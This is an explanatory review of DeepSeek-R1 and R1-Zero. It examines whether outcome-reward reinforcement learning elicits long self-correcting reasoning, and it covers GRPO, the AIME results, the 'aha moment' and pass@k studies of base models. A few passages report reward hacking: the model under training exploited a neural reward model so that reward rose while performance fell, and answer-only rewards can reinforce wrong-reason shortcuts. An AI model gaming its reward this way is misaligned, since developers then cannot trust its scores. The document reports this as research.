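# DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero as evidence that outcome-reward reinforcement learning elicits long reasoning

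## How R1-Zero was trained and what DeepSeek reported

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, alongside an experimental model, R1-Zero. Both write out long reasoning before they answer and score highly on competition mathematics. OpenAI had shown four months earlier, with its o1 models, that longer reasoning helps a model solve harder problems, but it had not published its training method. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the models. Its boldest claim, based on R1-Zero, was that a model can develop long, self-correcting reasoning without worked solutions to imitate if a program rewards it for correct final answers.

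Worked solutions are slow and expensive to collect. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argue that imitating them also confines a model to human ways of solving problems. A reward that needs only an answer key would ease both constraints, and developers could then hope to improve models further through more trial and error and longer answers. Other researchers took up the idea quickly. By September 2025, Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another," according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

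### Base models, imitation and rewards

A large language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to continue text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a competition problem, a base model may produce a solution or another problem, since both are plausible continuations. R1-Zero and R1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

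Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. For mathematics, the examples normally include intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because models solve more problems when they write these steps before answering.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores rather than examples. It writes its own attempts, a procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number scores higher than a careful one with a slip in the last line. When a program can check the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s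 AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that mathematics and code suit the method because their answers are verifiable, whereas human preferences about chatbot text are subjective.

### The training recipe

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning first. It placed each training question in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks through the problem and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. DeepSeek left out any request for reflection or a particular strategy so that it could observe the model's development without steering the content. Because the template specified reasoning before the answer, R1-Zero did not have to learn to produce a chain of thought on its own. The template did not specify how long to reason or whether to go back and check.

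The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. Mathematical answers had to match a reference number, expression or equation, code had to pass test cases, and science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists roughly 80,000 reasoning prompts in its January 2026 revision, which follows the Nature text and adds long appendices. That number seems inconsistent with the training schedule. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 passes through the data, implying about 208,000 questions. The list may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's, but DeepSeek has released only samples of its data, so outsiders cannot easily check.

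Each answer received an accuracy reward for a correct result and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside its tags, weighted equally. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model, a second network that scores an answer or its steps. Guo and colleagues explain that in long training runs, the model being trained tends to find outputs that score highly but are no better, which is known as reward hacking. They add that retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek saw reward hacking in its work on R1 when it used a neural reward model for helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

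At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of the 32 questions, 512 in all, and over the whole run it wrote about 5.3 million. The algorithm that turned their scores into updates was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

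where std is the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 are well formatted. A right answer earns 1 for accuracy and 1 for format, a total of 2, and a wrong answer earns 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (1 − 1.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The format reward cancels out, because every answer earned it.

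A correct answer has a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer, about +3.87 if it is the only one in sixteen. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. Format aside, the run can therefore make progress only on questions that the model already sometimes answers correctly. DeepSeek-V3-Base could sometimes answer even hard questions. Its starting score on the competition DeepSeek used as its main test works out to an average of two or three right answers in sixteen.

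The advantage then enters the quantity that training tries to increase:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192 and used each batch for sixteen successive updates, during which the model changed. Clipping the ratio limits how much one answer can change the model in a single update. The last term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek set its weight $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so over thousands of steps the model could move far from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

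Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including those in false starts. DeepSeek's claim relies on this mechanism. If answers in which the model rechecks its work tend to be right more often than the others in their group, rechecking will become more common, even though the reward does not depend on it directly. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when later text may overturn earlier text. PPO also applies its distance penalty to each token, and DeepSeek suspects that this discourages long answers. GRPO removes this source of pressure against length, but other researchers later found that GRPO can itself favor longer answers.

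### Accuracy, length and the word "wait"

DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong US high-school students with thirty problems across two papers. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, which DeepSeek estimates by averaging over many attempts at each problem. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. The first version of the preprint, in January 2025, gave a final figure of 71.0%, which many early discussions of R1 use. Both versions give 86.7%, or 26 of the thirty problems, for majority voting, in which the model answers each problem many times and only its most frequent answer counts.

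The base model is a weak point of comparison because it has never practiced answering questions, so measuring from its score somewhat overstates the gain. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose assistant that DeepSeek built on the same base, scores 39.2%, so other kinds of further training can evidently produce part of the improvement. R1-Zero still solves about twice as many of the problems as DeepSeek-V3 does. It also improved most where it had the most room to improve. On MATH, a standard collection of problems in five grades of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest grades reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there.

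The base model could have seen AIME 2024 problems in training, since its training text runs to July 2024, some months after the test took place. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten tokens with test questions or solutions, including about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero solves 88.1% of its problems, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so leaked answers are unlikely to account for much of the gain.

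Response length, the number of tokens in the model's reasoning and answer, rose along with accuracy. The average on training questions climbed steadily from hundreds of tokens into the thousands. DeepSeek also looked for self-reflection, text in which the model checks, doubts or revises its earlier steps. Three experts listed ten words to count, including "wait," "mistake," "verify," "but" and "however," and DeepSeek found that the count rose 5- to 7-fold during training.

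This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "but" and "however" appear in any argument, and an answer several times longer will contain several times as many of them even if its style has not changed. A rise in the count per thousand tokens would be stronger evidence. The pattern for "wait" alone is more striking because it does not follow the steady increase in length. According to the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1*, the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

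DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again. The published excerpt ends soon afterwards, as the model repeats the first squaring and considers a second, so it shows the model interrupting itself but not whether the interruption helped.

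### The token limit at step 8,200

DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens from then on. Guo and colleagues write in their methods section that raising the cap made both performance and response length jump substantially at that step. In the main text, they attribute the growth in thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications."

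The two statements cannot both be right about the whole curve. An answer that hits the cap before it reaches a result presumably earns no accuracy reward, so a cap discourages very long reasoning, and doubling the cap allows more of it. That change is an external modification in the ordinary sense. It cannot explain the earlier part of the curve, because length had been rising for thousands of steps under a constant cap. But the spike in "wait," which DeepSeek uses to identify its "aha moment," begins within a few hundred steps of the change. The model may have developed a new habit on its own around then, or it may have started to write "wait" more often because it had room to continue afterward. The published curves are consistent with either explanation.

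Readers of the January 2025 preprint could not have noticed the coincidence, because that version did not mention the change of limit. The detail appeared in the Nature article eight months later, when the "aha moment" was already famous. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek also responded to referees by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and adding information about training data and safety. The preprint had presented the episode as an aha moment for both the model and the researchers watching it, whereas the Nature article ties the phrase to the sudden rise in "wait," which other people can count.

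### How R1 differs

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and the model was poor at general writing. DeepSeek made R1, the product, by starting again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

The first stage was a "cold start," supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long worked examples. To produce these, DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural conversational style, then a language model rewrote more in that style and people checked its output. DeepSeek next applied reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero, but with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples on writing,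 factual questions and other general tasks. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000. A second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used neural reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage, calling the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests.

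| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024, pass@1 | Chinese olympiad 2024, pass@1 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0% | 73.9% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8% | 78.8% | 87.6% |

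R1's elaborate pipeline improved competition mathematics very little. R1 scores two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Its main advantage is in general usefulness. The Dev3 row also shows that a model can reach R1-Zero's AIME score by imitation alone, if the samples come from a model that reinforcement learning has already improved.

According to the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1*, the vivid patterns in R1's reasoning "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics." When DeepSeek prepared the cold-start examples, it preferred first-person reasoning with reflection and verification, mainly because users like it. R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person. R1 is the model most people have used, and its conversational, self-questioning style did much to spread the impression that it had taught itself to think. But that style is hardly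 evidence of what outcome rewards can produce without examples, so R1-Zero is the better model to examine for that question.

### One run, no control

R1-Zero was given no worked solutions after its base model was trained, yet it finished far above its starting point. If DeepSeek has described the run accurately, this one success is enough to show, even without a control group, that fine-tuning on worked solutions is not necessary. Media reports in January 2025 raised doubts about DeepSeek's account, suggesting that people at OpenAI believed it had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told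 Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the method works well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

Length and accuracy rose together over the same 10,400 steps, but this does not show that longer reasoning produced the additional correct answers, because training could have raised both separately. To test this, DeepSeek would have had to train a second model from the same base, with the same rewards and a tight limit on length. A run that kept the length cap at 32,768 tokens throughout would have shown how much of the late jump, and of the spike in "wait," came from doubling the cap.

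DeepSeek often uses the word "emerge," which implies that the behavior was absent before training. A curve that starts near zero doesn't establish this, because a behavior that a base model shows once in a few hundred answers would also look like zero, and GRPO is well suited to making rare, successful behavior common. Other researchers have since found self-reflection in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. The choice of base model also mattered, since DeepSeek's early attempts with much smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

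## What the base model could already do before reinforcement learning

### Self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether R1-Zero's self-reflection was new by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH in the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

The base model already showed self-reflection. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it stopped and wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. In a trigonometry problem, it wrote "Aha! I can use this." In a third answer, it rejected an invalid solution and proposed checking for an error.

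Liu and colleagues searched for a short list of phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again," that are stronger signs of self-reflection than "wait," which produced too many false positives. They combined this search with the judgment of a second language model. Their standard was lenient in that they counted a question if any one of eight answers to it contained self-reflection. Their result therefore shows that the behavior existed before reinforcement learning, but not that it was as common as it is in R1-Zero, or common at all.

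R1-Zero's correct answers to these questions averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and its incorrect answers were also about eight times as long. DeepSeek's count of reflective words rose only 5- to 7-fold during training, so R1-Zero may use such words no more often per character than the base model did. This comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different questions.

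According to the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek pre-trained the base model on web pages and e-books, which included so much mathematics and code that the model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data." DeepSeek credits this exposure with enabling it to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select and strengthen the good ones.

Some of those web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The base model's training text ends two months before OpenAI released o1, so the answers must have come from earlier models. They could have taught the base model to solve problems step by step, but they are less likely to have taught it to write thousands of tokens of checking and revision.

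### Whether second thoughts improve the answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had made the base model's existing self-reflection more useful. They sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero had shown self-reflection at least once in eight tries. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

That also means they were more accurate on slightly more than half, so this is weak evidence either way. The questions may also have been too easy for rechecking to help much, since R1-Zero already solves about 96% of MATH-500, a standard test set of 500 MATH problems.

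d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied the question on a larger scale, with more than a million chains of thought. They trained small models with GRPO and regularly tested them on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. They counted a "reasoning shift" only if the text contained an explicit cue, such as "wait," and GPT-4o judged that the model had really changed its plan. Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of the chains. They did not become more frequent with training, and they usually went with lower accuracy.

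One of the paper's comparisons makes shifts look worse than they are, because most of the smallest model's shifts occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved anyway. Across all tasks, 2.6% of this model's answers with a shift were right, compared with 16.4% of the others. On mathematics alone, the figures are 14.4% and 32.7%, and controlling for which problem the model was solving shrinks the difference to about 8 percentage points. On crosswords, answers with shifts were right more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

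A model may reconsider mainly when an attempt is already going badly, and many of those attempts would have failed anyway, so even the adjusted difference does not show that reconsidering does harm. Another experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fits this explanation. When they had the model answer each question again after adding a sentence that began, "Wait, we need to reconsider," accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

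The paper's summary links this gain to cases of high uncertainty, but the figure covers all 320,000 pairs of answers. The paper reports larger gains in the fifth of cases where the model was least certain of its next words. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than the expression of doubt. On crosswords and puzzles, the same prompt added less than half a point.

These models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained for at most 1,000 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. The smallest improved only from 31% to 35% on mathematics. The word "wait" spiked in R1-Zero's output only after step 8,000, so the lack of a rise in these shorter runs is weak evidence about R1-Zero.

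The paper also reports results for R1 itself, but they are hard to use. It gives R1's rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another. In the second set of figures, R1 solves only about half of MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek reports 97.3%, so something in the test evidently lowered its score. The search for shifts also covered at most 4,096 characters of each chain of thought, which is short for a model like R1.

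### Counting problems solved at least once

Other researchers set aside how a model writes and measured which problems it can solve if it gets many attempts. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a probability of $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A model can thus fail on almost every attempt and still count as able to solve the problem.

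To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. For each problem they then calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers chosen at random from the $n$ include at least one correct answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

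The trained models did better in single attempts, but the base models overtook them as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23.

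Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it along the way. Omni-MATH is a collection of olympiad-level problems.

| Training with GRPO | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

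Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Further training raised pass@1 a little and reduced pass@256, especially on the harder problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR raises the probability of some correct solutions the base model can already produce and lowers the probability of others it produces rarely. Less varied output explains only part of this, because a trained model still fell behind its base model at large $k$ when they made it sample as randomly.

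They go further and argue, on thinner evidence, that all of the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They measured how probable a trained model's answers were under its base model on only two AIME problems, and found that the answers resembled those the base model was most likely to write. Their published list of solved programming problems includes one that the trained model solved and its starting model did not. A base model would also produce any given solution if the number of attempts, $k$, were large enough, so the claim is meaningful only for practical values of $k$.

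The largest model in this study has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's 671 billion. R1-Zero solves 26 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems by majority vote, so it must have produced at least one right answer to each of those 26. For the same crossover to occur, DeepSeek-V3-Base would have to solve at least 27 problems in a practical number of attempts. Liu and colleagues measured DeepSeek-V3-Base's pass@k only up to eight attempts, and on the easier MATH questions.

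### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models do not guess uniformly, but a flawed solution can still end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues knew of this issue and themselves read some of the solutions. They chose problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. The trained models did similarly, with sound solutions for 23 of 25 and four of six.

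Such checks are harder than they sound. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, one of them to an AIME question about how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. The model first gets a negative number of residents, rejects that result as impossible, starts over twice and reaches the right answer, 73. In the final calculation, however, it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other.

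In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained with RLVR. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model check each one several times and reviewed some of its judgments themselves.

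With ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues found the same crossover as Yue and colleagues. When they required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition, where the base model needs only a few attempts to produce a sound solution. There was no improvement on Minerva, which they suggest is because DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

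This is a good reason to distrust pass@k on AIME, but guessing cannot explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Their programming comparisons are less direct evidence about base models, though, because they started from models that already had some further training. The automatic checker is another weakness, because it is a small model distilled from a later version of R1 and may favor the full, explicit style of a trained reasoning model over a base model's shorter solutions.

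Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why rewarding only answers should improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages that GRPO assigns in a large group are

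$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so training reinforces sound reasoning even though the reward doesn't measure it.

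The argument depends on $\alpha$ being greater than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the same update can reinforce a shortcut that often gives the right answer to a certain kind of question for the wrong reason. The argument does not conflict with Yue and colleagues' account of how RLVR works, since both describe training that makes sound reasoning more common among the model's own attempts.

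### Why one attempt matters more than 256

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%. Its pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, but the average number of attempts needed to get a right answer falls from 100 to fewer than two.

The difference is greater still for someone who does not know the answer. At a 1% success rate, 256 attempts contain two or three right answers on average, and the user has no easy way to find them. Majority voting works only if no single wrong answer appears more often than the right one. At a 60% success rate, the right answer almost always wins the vote. A high pass@256 is therefore useful mainly where a program can check the results, as in coding with a good set of tests.

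A higher success rate also makes further training more efficient. With a 1% success rate, a GRPO group of 16 answers includes a correct one only about 15% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal for accuracy. With a 60% success rate, nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers.

Whether such a change counts as a new ability depends partly on $k$. If the base model had solved the same problem once in a million attempts, its pass@256 would have been almost zero, and training would appear to have created the ability. The reinforcement learning could have worked the same way in both cases.

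### Drawing out reasoning without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more likely, prompting or sampling a base model differently should give some of the same benefit. Prompts do have a large effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a recent base model, shows that base models generally score higher on MATH-500 when the worked examples in the prompt are longer. However, those examples give the model solutions to imitate, which R1-Zero did not have. On harder problems, the AliceAI developers sample many answers and leave out the examples, because examples can restrict how long a model reasons. They find that recent base models from Qwen and NVIDIA can solve difficult problems this way, even when correct answers are infrequent.

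In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed how answers are sampled from the base model, without using examples or an answer key. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a whole answer, they sample that answer in proportion to $p^\alpha$ rather than $p$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This makes likely answers even more likely.

Karan and Du's method sharpens the distribution over whole solutions, whereas lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to reduce randomness, sharpens the choice of each token separately. In an example adapted from theirs, first step A leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and first step B leads to three solutions with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 10%. Raising each solution's probability to the power $\alpha=2$ gives A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and B a weight of $0.25^2+0.25^2+0.1^2=0.135$, so A becomes the more likely start.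 Sharpening only the first step would instead compare $0.4^2$ with $0.6^2$, since B's total probability is 60%, and would favor B even more strongly than before. The method therefore favors a step that leads to one strong solution over a step that leads to several weaker ones.

Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes part of an answer, then their algorithm picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything from there. The algorithm compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. It repeats this many times before the model continues with the next part. The method needs no training but uses much more computation for each answer.

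Karan and Du tested two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and a smaller Phi-3.5 model that had already been trained to follow instructions. With one attempt per problem, their method nearly matched GRPO training on MATH-500 and could beat it on HumanEval, a programming test outside the GRPO models' mathematics training. Its answers also stayed varied, so its pass@k was much higher than the GRPO models'.

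For small models, much of GRPO's gain can come from choosing better among answers that are already likely under the base model. The method can succeed only where the base model gives correct solutions a relatively high probability as a whole. It is unknown whether this holds for DeepSeek-V3-Base on competition problems. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME is also much larger than the gains these experiments had to reproduce.

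## Experiments on what causes longer reasoning and better results

DeepSeek's single run of R1-Zero is not enough to separate the possible causes of longer answers and higher scores. Researchers working with smaller models can repeat the training many times and change the algorithm, the base model or the training questions.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Liu and colleagues identified GRPO as a possible cause of the growing length of R1-Zero's answers, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. In its original 2024 form, the algorithm divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer.

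In the earlier example, 4 of 16 answers are right and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token −0.00058 if a wrong answer is 1,000 tokens long, but −0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. This penalty per token is ten times weaker for the longer answer, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Right answers have an advantage of +1.73, and dividing it by length gives each token ten times more in the shorter answer, which favors brevity.

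This makes the bias a poor explanation for why R1-Zero's correct answers grew longer, since they grew about as much as its wrong ones. The bias could still be responsible, because a model writes correct and wrong answers with the same habits, so a habit that lengthens wrong answers may also lengthen correct ones.

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right." They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both versions. At first, answers grew longer as rewards rose with either version. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same. In these small models, some of the extra length came from the algorithm and did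 not improve accuracy.

It is unclear whether R1-Zero had this bias, and only DeepSeek's training code could settle the question. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, but the code may not have followed it exactly, because the formula treats each answer as a single unit while the paper elsewhere describes clipping as affecting individual tokens. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, the older algorithm. All five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not.

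### Length and accuracy can come apart

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, the latter a set of grade-school questions. Their version of GRPO gives every token in a group the same weight, which removes the length bias, but answers still grew longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 training steps, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 11.3% to 29.2%. Outcome rewards can therefore lengthen answers without this bias.

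The tenth model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 37.2% to 59.5%, one of the largest gains in the study, while the length of its completed answers barely changed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it had little room to write more, since it can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, and that the MATH problems were too easy for it to need longer answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, began to write shorter answers when they trained it on easy problems, but it also ended up less accurate than when they trained it on hard ones.

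Answers can also become much longer without becoming more accurate. This happened to Mistral-7B on the hardest training set, where it rarely earned a reward, and to Llama-3.1-8B when Zeng and colleagues penalized answers in the wrong format. Mistral-7B often wrote until it hit the token limit even in its main run, which used easy problems, and some of this text was gibberish in several languages.

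To see what the extra text contained, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label four behaviors in the answers: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and going through cases. They adapted this scheme from Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking appeared in almost no answers before training and in about half afterward. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which already showed these behaviors often, the rates hardly changed.

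In DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPT-4o detected more and more self-checking over the course of training while words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare, so counting words would have missed some of the increase. GPT-4o's counts are probably too high, because it was instructed to look actively for beneficial behaviors and longer answers gave it more to find. But the instructions were the same before and after training, so a rise from near zero to about half is hard to dismiss. Reinforcement learning seems able to make self-reflection common in a model that rarely showed it, which is close to what DeepSeek claimed for R1-Zero.

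### How much depends on the base model

DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models' answers grew longer but also more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large base model.

Another experiment in the same paper, however, is useful evidence that outcome rewards can work without examples from o1-style reasoning models. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which it chose because the model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, and so could not have learned from such models' output. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's release, the scores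 were 18.1% and 4.6%. The trained model's final score is still far below R1-Zero's.

DeepSeek does not explain why one 7-billion-parameter model failed and another succeeded. Results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that size is only part of the reason. After training, their four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had very different average scores on AIME 2024: 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.6% for DeepSeek-Math-7B, 15.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 24.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison is not perfectly even because they trained the Qwen models on harder problems, but they chose the problems to suit each model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite two other studies that found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, one by Gandhi and colleagues and one called *Spurious Rewards*.

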